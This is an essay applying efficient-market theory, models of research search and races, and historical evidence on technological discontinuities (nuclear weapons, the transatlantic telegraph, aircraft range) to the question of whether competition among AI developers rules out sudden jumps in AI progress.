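Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, distinguished three forms of the efficient-market hypothesis by the information that prices are supposed to reflect. The weak form covers only past prices. If a share's past movements showed that it would rise on Friday, traders would buy it on Thursday. The semi-strong form adds obviously public information, such as a company's annual earnings, and the strong form adds information that only a particular group has. Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. Even so, he called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" and didn't expect it to be literally true.

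A semi-strong claim about AI would be that developers already use every worthwhile idea in the published literature. A strong claim would be that no developer ever gains from a secret method. Christiano's argument requires something close to the semi-strong claim. It doesn't require the strong one, because rivals who don't know a secret method may achieve the same gain another way.

An available gain in AI that nobody has taken corresponds to a mispriced share, but the curve of AI progress doesn't correspond to a share price. Farmer and Lo (1999) explain in *Frontiers of finance* that the more efficient a market is, the more random its price changes are. Continuous AI progress, by contrast, would be fairly predictable. Efficient prices can also jump. If a developer announced tomorrow that it had unexpectedly found a way to train models for a tenth of the cost, its share price would rise sharply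 within minutes. The stock market would be working efficiently even though AI progress had jumped that day. Efficiency therefore rules out only jumps that come from gains people could have seen and taken earlier.

### How trading removes a mispricing

Suppose a share trades at $90 and a few analysts work out that it is worth $100. Their buying raises the price until the remaining gap no longer covers the cost of trading, perhaps at $99. They don't have to convince anybody. People who have never looked at the company's accounts now pay roughly the correct price.

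This work can pay extremely well. Farmer and Lo calculate that a dollar invested in one-month US Treasury bills in January 1926 would have grown to $14 by the end of 1996, and a dollar in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to $1,370. An investor who switched each month to whichever of the two was about to do better would have turned the dollar into about $2.3 billion. Nobody has such foresight, but even a little of it is valuable, so many people look for it.

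Fama listed three conditions that together would guarantee efficiency: trading is free, information is free to everyone, and everyone agrees on what that information means for prices. Real markets don't meet these conditions, but he argued that they can still be efficient. It may be enough for "sufficient numbers" of investors to have ready access to the information. Disagreement doesn't make a market inefficient unless some investors consistently value shares better than the market does, so a price can be accurate even when most people misjudge it.

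### Why some mispricing remains

Finding out what a share is worth usually costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that this makes perfect efficiency impossible. If prices already contained everything worth knowing, nobody who paid for information could earn the money back, so people would stop paying. Prices would then contain no information, and the first person to pay for some would make a large profit. The market settles at a point in between, where informed traders gain just enough to cover their costs.

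In their model, traders can learn one part of a share's return by paying a cost *c*, while the rest is pure chance. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the fraction of the learnable variation that prices fail to reveal is

(e^(2*ac*) − 1) ÷ *n*

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the rest. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.05, prices miss about 11% of what traders could learn. Doubling the cost of information raises this to about 22%.

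If research works in a similar way, the remaining gains in AI should be worth about what they cost to find. A developer may reasonably ignore a saving of $1 billion if finding it would take $900 million of experiments that might fail. Testing a new training method generally costs far more than reading a company's accounts, so we should expect more to remain undiscovered in AI than in share prices.

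Traders who know about a mispricing may still be unable to act on it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the hypothetical example of two identical contracts to deliver German bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange immediately demands 5,000 marks from the trader. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, despite being right about the mispricing.

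Most of these traders are specialists who manage other people's money, and their investors often can't tell bad luck from bad judgment. In an example from Shleifer and Vishny, scaled up to dollars, fund managers put $20 million into an asset that is worth $100 but sells for $90. The price then falls to about $76. Money invested now would earn 31% when the price recovers, up from 11% before, but losses and withdrawals have cut the managers' fund to about $16 million, so they have to sell some of what they hold. Something like this happened in 1990 and 1991, when many funds bought commercial bank shares as prices fell, then had to sell when prices kept falling. Many of the funds didn't survive to earn the very high returns that followed.

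A research director who has spent two years on an approach without results may also lose her budget just before the approach starts to work. Her executives, like the funds' investors, have to judge work they don't fully understand by its recent results. The comparison isn't exact, because two years of failure is evidence against an approach, whereas a wider gap between two bond prices makes the trade more attractive.

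People with little money can sometimes get around these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small traders who investigate overvalued companies and profit by credibly revealing what they find. Similarly, a researcher who can't afford a large training run can publish a convincing small experiment and leave the large run to a richer laboratory, although the researcher may get little of the profit.

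### Research compared with trading

Whether competition removes a gain thus depends on several practical conditions. Shares in large companies meet most of them, while new drugs and new methods of training AI models meet only some.

| Condition | Liquid share | New drug | New AI training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many informed searchers | Thousands of analysts and traders, though fewer specialists in difficult trades | A limited number of specialized teams, spread over many diseases | Many people can try ideas on small models, but few can test them at the frontier |
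| Gains visible in advance | Partly, from accounts and the prices of similar assets | The need is obvious, but whether a compound will work is not | The value of cheaper training is obvious, but which method will provide it is not |
| Appropriability | High: the buyer owns the share | Fairly high if a patent covers the compound | Mixed: rivals may copy the method, but its inventor can use it first |
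| Small bets possible | Yes, down to a single share | Yes in the laboratory, but not in large human trials | Yes if the method also helps small models |
| Quick feedback | Constant prices, though a correction may take years | Usually years | Days or weeks for small models, months for the largest |
| A way to profit from others' mistakes | Often, by selling borrowed shares | Mainly by developing the drug that others neglected | Mainly by building a better model |

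The table simplifies appropriability, the share of an invention's value that its inventor can keep. Research laboratories produce information, which is hard to sell. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for nothing. Using an invention also tends to reveal it, employees take their knowledge to new jobs, and patents give only partial protection. Arrow concluded that private companies would do too little research, especially basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers.

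An AI developer can profit from a method by using it instead of selling it. A method that cuts training costs by 10% saves $1 billion a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on training, but only $1 million for one that spends $10 million, though it costs both the same to discover. The largest developers therefore have good reason to look for savings, even if rivals will copy them within a year. An outsider with a good idea but no data center has to sell the idea, and so still faces Arrow's problem.

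Arrow also tentatively suggested that markets are biased against major inventions, even when the inventor can charge whatever royalty users will pay. Suppose a product costs $60 to make and competition keeps its price at $60. People buy 40 units a day, and would buy one more for every dollar off the price. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge manufacturers $10 a unit and collect $400 a day. The price stays at $60, so the inventor keeps the whole gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to $10 earns most by charging $45 a unit, which lowers the price to $55 and brings in $2,025 a day. Customers get about $210 a day of the benefit. But the inventor still keeps about 90% of the gain and earns five times as much as from the smaller invention, so this bias is a weak reason to expect companies to overlook large improvements.

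Risk is probably a bigger obstacle. Arrow pointed out that nobody can fully insure a research project, because insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large company can insure itself to some extent by running many projects that are each small compared with its income. AI developers can do this with any change they can test on small models, but not easily with a method that shows its value only in a training run costing $1 billion.

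How quickly people get feedback probably also affects where they look. Shleifer and Vishny observe that professional traders concentrate on bonds and currencies, where they can work out values with some confidence and collect their profits quickly. They avoid some trades that pay well on average because the wait is long and the interim results are erratic. For example, buying shares that were cheap relative to earnings or assets had beaten the S&P 500 in only about 60% of one-year periods, though much more reliably over five years. If researchers behave similarly, they will search much more thoroughly for improvements they can measure within a month than for those that take five years.

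Even public information can be hard to use. A hundred published techniques form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody can test all of them in large models. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, repeats his earlier, more sweeping claim that fully efficient prices would require computations that are almost certainly infeasible. Even if he is wrong about share prices, researchers could know all the parts of a major advance without knowing which ones to combine.

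Research differs most from trading when most people are wrong. An investor who thinks a share is overvalued can often profit by selling borrowed shares, which helps to correct the price even if nine investors in ten disagree. A developer who recognizes a good training method that most others ignore has no equivalent trade. As with Yudkowsky's overpriced houses, recognizing the mistake isn't enough to remove it. The developer has to make the method work, which may take years and a great deal of computing power. Once it succeeds, though, the others can see that they were wrong and are likely to switch quickly. Research can therefore correct a widespread mistake suddenly, producing the kind of jump that competition was supposed to prevent.

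### The vaccine that nobody could invent

Farmer and Lo show that applying strict market efficiency outside finance can lead to false conclusions. They imagine a company trying to develop an AIDS vaccine that could earn billions of dollars. In a strictly efficient market, somebody would already have made the vaccine if it were possible. Since nobody has, it would follow that the company is wasting its time. In 1950 the same argument would have ruled out the polio vaccine, which came into general use in 1955.

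A valuable invention can be missing for years without anyone having overlooked an easy gain, because it can't be bought immediately like an underpriced share. Suppose a successful vaccine would earn its maker $10 billion, and an attempt to develop one costs $800 million and has a 5% chance of success. The expected income is only $500 million, so a sensible company doesn't make the attempt. Then an animal experiment raises the chance to 20%. The expected income is now $2 billion, and several companies start work, but they take ten years to finish.

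A weaker version of the efficient-market argument still applies to research. Farmer and Lo allow for consistent profits in an efficient market if people earn them through unusual skill, effort or innovation. A large gain may therefore remain available in research, but people shouldn't expect it to be easy if many capable rivals have had the same opportunity. Because research takes time, they should also consider that rivals may already be working on a gain that nobody has achieved yet.

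Farmer and Lo also treat efficiency as a matter of degree, as it is for refrigerators. A buyer would prefer one that is 40% efficient to one that is 35% efficient, but wouldn't expect to find one that is 100% efficient. Farmer and Lo report that in computer models of markets, price patterns tend to disappear as traders learn to exploit them, but only over an extended period in which the traders can make substantial profits. New patterns may appear in the meantime. The length of this delay matters a great deal for AI. If developers need two years to exploit a new opportunity, they should have exploited most of those that are five years old, but not those that cheaper computing power created last year. The faster opportunities appear, the more of them will be unexploited at any moment.

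### When the reasoning holds

Efficient-market reasoning is a good guide to a technology when several groups have the money and knowledge to pursue an improvement, can see roughly what it would be worth, and can test it for much less than that. They must also be able to keep enough of the benefit to justify the effort, and they must have had more time than the work requires. If nobody has made the improvement under these conditions, it is probably harder or less valuable than it looks. Modest changes to how developers train today's large models often meet these conditions, since a developer can try them on small models within weeks and keep any savings.

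The reasoning becomes unreliable when even one of these conditions is far from met. Capable rivals can leave a good approach unused for years if it produces no results until someone has spent $1 billion on it, or if it takes ten years and their investors will wait only two. The reasoning also fails for an improvement nobody has thought of yet, however much rivals would spend on it if they knew.

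## How the number of competing researchers affects the size of discoveries

More competition might make each advance in a technology smaller, or it might only make the same advances arrive sooner. Economists separate the two possibilities by treating research as a series of draws from a pool of possible techniques. Each draw costs money and yields one technique of unpredictable quality. People normally use only the best technique they have for a given job, so a draw matters only if it beats everything found so far. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) uses this idea to work out which projects an organization should try first, and *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a model of technological progress on it.

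### How much a new record adds

The size of a new record depends on how rare techniques become near the top of the pool. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so that techniques become about 2.7 times as rare with every 10 points of quality. If a new technique beats the current best, *b*, the chance that it does so by more than *y* points is

e^(−(*b* + *y*)/10) ÷ e^(−*b*/10) = e^(−*y*/10)

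The current best no longer appears in the formula, so a new record beats the old one by 10 points on average, whether the old one was 20 or 200 and however many people were searching.

A Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe large fortunes, is much more unequal. If its exponent is *a*, a new record has a probability of *r*^(−*a*) of being more than *r* times as good as the old one, again regardless of how good the old one was. The average ratio of the new record to the old is *a* ÷ (*a* − 1), which is 1.5 when *a* is 3 and 3 when *a* is 1.5.

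If quality is instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, a new record is equally likely to fall anywhere between the old record and 100. On average it halves the remaining gap, so a record of 80 is followed by one of about 90, then one of about 95.

The expected number of records is the same for all three pools. If the attempts are independent, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The expected number in 100 attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, counting the first attempt as a record. In 10,000 attempts it is only about 9.8.

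| Pool of techniques | Average new record | Expected best of 100 attempts | Expected best of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average 10 | 10 points better | 52 | 98 |
| Pareto, exponent 3, minimum 10 | 1.5 times as good | 63 | 292 |
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | Half of the remaining gap | 99.0 | 99.99 |

A hundred companies can make 10,000 attempts in the time one company takes to make 100. In the exponential and Pareto pools, the hundred companies get much further than the single company, but their steps are just as large. The steps shrink to almost nothing only in the uniform pool.

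How large a discovery seems also depends on the measure. When a test score rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the second gain looks smaller, but each gain halves the number of errors. If a single error can ruin a week's work, the second gain may be worth as much as the first. Conversely, the same 10-point step in the exponential pool is a 19% improvement on a record of 52 but only 10% on a record of 98.

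### Measuring the steps in years of progress

How many years of progress an advance is worth also depends on how often records arrive. In a pool that never changes, each doubling of the total number of attempts adds about 0.7 records on average. A field therefore gets about 0.7 records on average between its tenth and twentieth years, whether it makes 10 attempts a year or 1,000. The busier field has better techniques, but if the pool is exponential or Pareto, its next record will be worth as many years of progress as the quieter field's. Records keep coming at a steady rate only if the total number of attempts keeps doubling at regular intervals. If it doubles every year, the field gets about 0.7 records a year.

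Real researchers learn from earlier discoveries and stop trying techniques that are now obviously poor. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of notes on Kortum's model, represents this by making the worst technique in the pool improve along with the best. Suppose the exponent is 3 and the worst new technique is always half as good as the best existing one. Then one discovery in eight, or (1/2)³, is an improvement, and the average improvement is 50%. Eight discoveries a year bring about one improvement, and eighty bring about ten, still averaging 50% each. An average improvement therefore equals about five weeks of progress at the faster rate, compared with a year at the slower one.

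The busier field also makes very large advances more often. In either field, one improvement in 1,000 is at least tenfold, so the quieter field expects one every thousand years and the busier field one every century. But a tenfold advance is worth about seven years of progress in the quieter field and only about eight months in the busier one. (Because the improvements are uneven, the quieter field's growth compounds at about 40% a year, not 50%.)

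A ten-year jump in the quieter field requires about a 28-fold improvement, which happens once in 22,000 improvements. If the field had only one improvement a decade, more than a third of them would be worth at least ten years of progress. In this model, jumps come mainly from fields where improvements are rare. Adding researchers prevents jumps if it makes improvements more frequent, which it does when the pool keeps improving but not when it is fixed.

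The model also treats every technique as indivisible. If partial versions are useful, rivals will probably release them one at a time, as Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions implies. Otherwise, with more rivals, somebody just finds the whole technique sooner. More rivals therefore make the steps smaller only if quality has a ceiling or partial versions are useful.

### What the pool of ideas looks like

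The evidence on which distribution real ideas follow is indirect. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that historians of science don't usually report failures. The published record therefore shows mostly the best ideas.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* infers the shape of the pool from economic growth. Research effort had risen exponentially while patenting stayed constant, and productivity had continued to grow. A Pareto pool can produce this pattern. With an exponent of 3, each doubling of total attempts makes the best technique about 26% better, however good it already is, so steady growth in research brings steady growth in productivity. In the exponential pool in the table, each doubling adds about 7 points, which is a 13% gain from 52 but only a 7% gain from 98, so percentage growth keeps slowing.

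An exponential pool could also produce steady growth if past research kept improving it fast enough. Kortum argues that this explanation has a limit, because patents per researcher wouldn't have fallen as they did if past research had improved the pool too much. This is a reasonable argument that ideas are very unequal, but it concerns the whole economy and depends on the search model being roughly right. We can't get the exponent for AI research from it, and lowering the exponent from 3 to 1.5 would make the average new record three times as good as the last one instead of 1.5 times.

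A few large companies also contribute a disproportionate share of innovation. That fits a Pareto pool, but a company with thousands of researchers would contribute a lot even if all ideas were equally good.

### Holding back a finished gain

Economists have also modeled competing researchers as runners in a race. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical companies pay for research, and the first to succeed wins a prize of fixed size. Each company succeeds at random, at a constant rate that depends on its spending, and the rates add up. Suppose a company on its own would succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it expects to take two years. With ten companies, each spends less because it is less likely to win, and its rate might fall to 0.2. Their combined rate would then be 2 a year, so one of them would succeed in six months on average. Loury finds that rivalry always brings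 the invention forward in this way, but the size of the prize doesn't change.

Rivalry limits how long the winner can hold back an invention. A developer that has finished an improvement might want to wait six months before releasing it, so that it can add others. If rivals would independently release the same improvement at a combined rate of *R* a year, the chance that none does so within *t* years is e^(−*Rt*). With one rival that succeeds at a rate of once a year, the chance that the developer is still ahead after six months is e^(−0.5), or 61%, and with ten such rivals it falls to e^(−5), or 0.7%.

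Whether the developer waits depends on what it would gain. Suppose it can earn $1 billion by releasing the improvement now, or wait six months and earn $3 billion from a better product, but nothing if a rival gets there first. With one rival, the developer has a 61% chance of getting there first, so waiting is worth about $1.8 billion on average. With two, waiting is worth $1.1 billion, slightly more than releasing now. With three, it is worth about $670 million, so the developer releases the improvement immediately.

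A developer that makes one improvement a month will release six of them together if it can safely wait, but one at a time if it has several close rivals. Competition therefore shrinks the steps that customers see, even when it doesn't affect the size of the discoveries.

The calculation depends on the rivals' combined rate of discovery more than on their number. If each of ten rivals would need 20 years on average to find the improvement, their combined rate is 0.5 a year, and there is a 78% chance that none of them finds it within six months. The calculation also depends heavily on whether the rivals work independently. If there is a 30% chance that all ten are following an approach that can't produce the improvement, the chance that none of them finds it is at least 30%, rather than 0.7%.

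Releasing an improvement can also tell rivals where to look. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which found that semiconductor research was very advanced in many places by the end of 1947, and that perhaps 25 organizations could have made a transistor just from knowing it was possible. A developer with that kind of secret has a good reason to keep it, especially if it can use the improvement internally before releasing it.

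Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this kind of secrecy between two AI companies that choose how fast to advance. In one version, a company's new capabilities stay hidden, and earn it nothing, until it deploys them after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If both companies have been moving at half their maximum speed and one secretly switches to full speed, it can get three months of full-speed progress ahead with a six-month lag, or a year ahead with a two-year lag. Neither company's capability can jump, because the model sets a maximum speed, so the model helps explain how leads arise but not how large individual discoveries are.

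### Which projects rivals choose

So far the number of attempts has mattered more than what the researchers try. Weitzman asks in what order a single organization should try its options. In his example, a company can develop a fairly safe process that will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability, or a long shot that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. After costs and delays, the safe process is worth 55.5 on its own and the long shot only 19.7. Yet the company does slightly better by trying the long shot first, with an expected gain of 56.3 instead of 55.9. If the long shot fails, the safe process is still available. If the company starts with the safe process and saves 100, the long shot is no longer worth trying, so the company never learns whether it would have saved 240.

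A company that followed Weitzman's rule would therefore look for many of its largest gains early. But the advantage in his example is tiny, and he leaves out parallel research, lessons from one project that apply to another, and new opportunities that appear during the search. A rival could also release the safe process while the company was still working on the long shot.

Dasgupta and Maskin consider two companies working in parallel. The company with the better result collects its whole value, and society uses only that result. They find that the companies choose projects that are too similar. When one company moves to an unusual approach, its rival becomes more likely to be the only one that succeeds. This benefits the rival and society, but the company that moved gets nothing for it, so it doesn't move far enough.

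Having many researchers has much less effect when their projects are similar. If ten teams each have a 20% chance of success and work on unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If they all depend on the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. Likewise, if most of the 10,000 attempts in the table were variations on one method, they would amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent attempts.

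The two companies may also gamble too much. Dasgupta and Maskin compare a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 5 with one whose result ranges from 3 to 6. Both average 4.5. If the results are in billions of dollars and both companies choose the safer project, each expects to earn $2.33 billion. If one switches to the riskier project, its expected income rises by about $280 million, while its rival's falls by about $56 million. Society gains only the difference, about $220 million, yet the company would pay up to about $280 million more for the riskier project. Rivals can take large gambles on a popular approach and still neglect an unusual one.

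*The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, is more favorable to competition. It finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dasgupta and Maskin, who consider only two companies and compare the companies' choices with the best possible ones. Stronger competition could bring the variety of projects closer to the ideal but still leave it too low.

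Companies also have to choose which problems to work on. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that a fixed number of researchers will crowd into the problems with the highest expected return. In its simplest example, a researcher working alone has a 37.5% chance of solving a problem, and two working on the same problem have a 50% chance between them. Suppose one problem is worth $4 billion and another $2 billion. The researchers produce an expected $2.25 billion if they split up, but only $2 billion if both work on the larger problem. Both still choose the larger problem, because each expects to earn $1 billion there and would expect only $750 million from switching to the smaller one.

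Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the market solves the best problems too soon because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner might leave it until researchers were free, but a competitor who waits will probably lose it. The market therefore leaves fewer valuable problems open than a good planner would. If the values of problems follow a Pareto distribution, allocating researchers properly could produce up to about 20% more value, and the losses can be much larger when researchers have to pay to switch problems.

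This supports the competition argument for opportunities that everybody can see. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that people know what a solution would be worth before they start, so their model doesn't apply to gains that nobody has recognized. A small improvement that is almost certain to work may also offer a higher return per researcher than a large one that probably won't. Bryan and Lemus (2017) similarly find in *The direction of innovation* that companies race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, though they also work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. AI developers may therefore have reasons besides slow feedback to prefer quick improvements to a much larger gain that needs years of work.

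## Whether heavily researched technologies have fewer jumps

If rivals take large gains early, technologies that many people were working hard to improve should have jumped less often than technologies that few people cared about. Historical records might settle whether this happened, but the search models can't, because their results depend on what the pool of ideas looks like.

The largest set of cases comes from the survey of past technologies by AI Impacts. Its researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, which produced about ninety candidates. The researchers haven't investigated many of these, often because they found no data, and they ended up with 21 case studies covering 38 trends. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a post announcing the results,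 gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in others.)

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record. A gain equal to 100 years of progress that comes five years after the previous record is a jump of 95 years. A field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once has no jump by this measure. The researchers called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if one of them judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

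They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all 14.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
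| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
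| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Such jumps happened only about once per trend per thousand years, but AI Impacts calculates that they accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

The researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, so they treat 32% as roughly an upper limit on the rate for technology in general. But they may have missed some jumps, since many of the records cover only part of a technology's history. The data are also rough. Grace expected more work to correct many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

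### A less selective list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology and judged them himself, relying mainly on the encyclopedia entries. He thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass the tests for a large, robust jump, which gives a stricter estimate of 4 in 50, or 8%.

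One of the survey's researchers objected that Sempere's categories vary greatly in breadth. Robotics includes many separate technologies and condoms only a few, so a broad category is likely to contain a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere then split his list by breadth and found big jumps in 5 of the 21 broad categories and 7 of the 29 narrower ones, about 24% of each. Medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories. These samples are small, but they provide no evidence that breadth explains the big jumps.

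Another critic suggested that several of Sempere's 12 cases are jumps in things that nobody was competing to improve. When the printing press arrived, Europe was producing perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. About 25,000 people worked full time copying them, but probably far fewer were trying to improve the process. Petroleum use also rose suddenly, but people wanted heat, light and transport, and nobody had been trying to maximize the amount of petroleum used.

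The same can't be true of nuclear weapons, rockets, spaceflight or radar, which governments funded heavily. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last, and Sempere counted the whole episode as a jump because it happened quickly. His critic replied that more effort brings faster progress, as people who expect continuous progress would predict.

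Both descriptions of radar are reasonable, and the disagreement comes from not separating a sudden increase in effort from sustained high effort. A sudden increase can cause a jump, since a field whose budget rises tenfold may make as much progress in one year as it previously made in many. The competition argument is about effort that has been high for decades, which should make jumps less likely because people have already had time to find the easy gains.

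### Why the survey can't give a rate

Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions the survey left open. The project's working data include guesses, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how much effort people were putting into improving a metric. Only 15 of the 88 jumps have a score, and all 15 come from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The eight large jumps average 2.75 and the seven smaller ones 2.71. This comparison also counts several events twice, because the same ship or aircraft often set records for both passengers and weapons.

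A bigger problem is that trends without jumps have no effort scores. Four of the jumps scored 4 for effort, which would be a high rate among five heavily researched trends but a low one among a hundred. Scoring the trends that never jumped would be a fairly modest project. A better test would use technologies that nobody had chosen for their jumps, such as the 53 whose cost histories Farmer and Lafond published in 2016, though somebody would still have to match each one with yearly research spending.

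Those figures would have to be yearly because a jump can attract research effort. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, after the first ceramic superconductor was found in 1986, researchers quickly found a series of better ones. Heavy effort and large jumps could therefore occur in the same field even if effort makes jumps less likely.

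The survey's indirect evidence comes from sorting the trends by what they measure. Some measure a feature that is useful but isn't the main reason to build the product, such as the size of a ship. Others measure something close to the purpose of the work, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
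|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics combined. This roughly fits Christiano's argument. Shipowners, for example, compete for profit and care about size only as far as it helps them make one, so size can change abruptly while profitability changes slowly.

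The gap looks larger than it is, though. Ship sizes and structure heights account for 46 of the 88 jumps, and the survey used four overlapping measures of structure height, so the Eiffel Tower and the Empire State Building each appear several times. Some of the height records also go back thousands of years, which leaves more time for jumps. The difference is smaller if we count only whether a trend ever jumped. By that measure, 81% of product features jumped, compared with 33% of performance measures, of which there were only six. Technical features jumped much less than product features, even though they also aren't the main aim of most projects. Grace adds that people may be better at noticing jumps in some kinds of metric, and so more likely to suggest them. The table mildly supports the competition argument.

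### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest example to reconcile with the view that research effort prevents jumps. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Between gunpowder and the best chemical explosive of 1942, this rose from 0.5 to 1.85, doubling about once every 600 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500, which is slightly more than 11 further doublings, or almost 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still finds a jump of more than 3,000 years when it assumes a straight-line trend. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

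Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, tries to explain why nuclear weapons involved both so much effort and so large a jump. Nuclear reactions typically release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, but she doesn't think this fully explains it. Jet engines can also drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet car to beat the piston cars wasn't much faster. She isn't sure why, but suggests that people may generally introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, before it works well.

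Grace answers that people couldn't have started with a weak nuclear bomb. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and below that mass there is no nuclear explosion. She argues that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and done a little research every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones.

A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with poor-quality plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the United States later built a weapon with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. But a weak bomb would have made progress smoother only if it had been much easier to build than a strong one. Another reader asked whether this was true in 1945, and nobody in the discussion knew.

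The lack of a cheap first version also helps to explain the spending. Grace compares it to a shop that sells toothpaste only in large buckets. A customer will probably buy a bucket, even though a small tube would have been better value. Similarly, a government that can't buy something between a conventional bomb and a nuclear one may pay for the nuclear bomb, particularly during a world war.

The timing matters at least as much. Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939, only six years before the first explosion. Before then, people could improve explosives only by chemical means, however hard they competed. The enormous effort to build nuclear weapons was therefore very recent. The case shows that a large effort can produce a large jump when people discover a possibility that is already very valuable. It is poor evidence about a field where rivals have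 been pursuing the same possibility for decades.

The jump also depends on measuring explosive power by weight. AI Impacts estimates that each extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with roughly $10,500 for TNT itself. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison makes nuclear weapons look relatively more expensive than they were, since their price covers a whole bomb and the TNT price covers only the explosive. Even so, the bombs weren't obviously a cheaper source of explosive power at first. This gives some support to the view that value for money improves continuously, but it is much less reassuring about sudden gains in military power, because an army would pay a great deal to put so much explosive power into one aircraft.

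### Jumps at a threshold

Several of the other large jumps also came from technologies that people were working hard to develop. Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. In 1865 the cable snapped after his ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, and the company had nothing to sell because an unfinished cable couldn't carry messages across the ocean. The cable laid the following year worked at once. Funding had been scarce between the attempts, so more rivals might well have brought the cable forward by years, but they would hardly have made the jump smaller.

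The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic depended on a different kind of threshold, the aircraft's range. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When a modified bomber did so in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had the range, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft speed had improved gradually for years, but the transatlantic record rose all at once when aircraft gained enough range to make the crossing. Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, and Grace thinks that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

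Yudkowsky's objection about missing pieces fits these cases better than neglect does. Competition had kept aircraft improving steadily, but it didn't prevent a jump in the one use that required a minimum range.

### The *Great Eastern*

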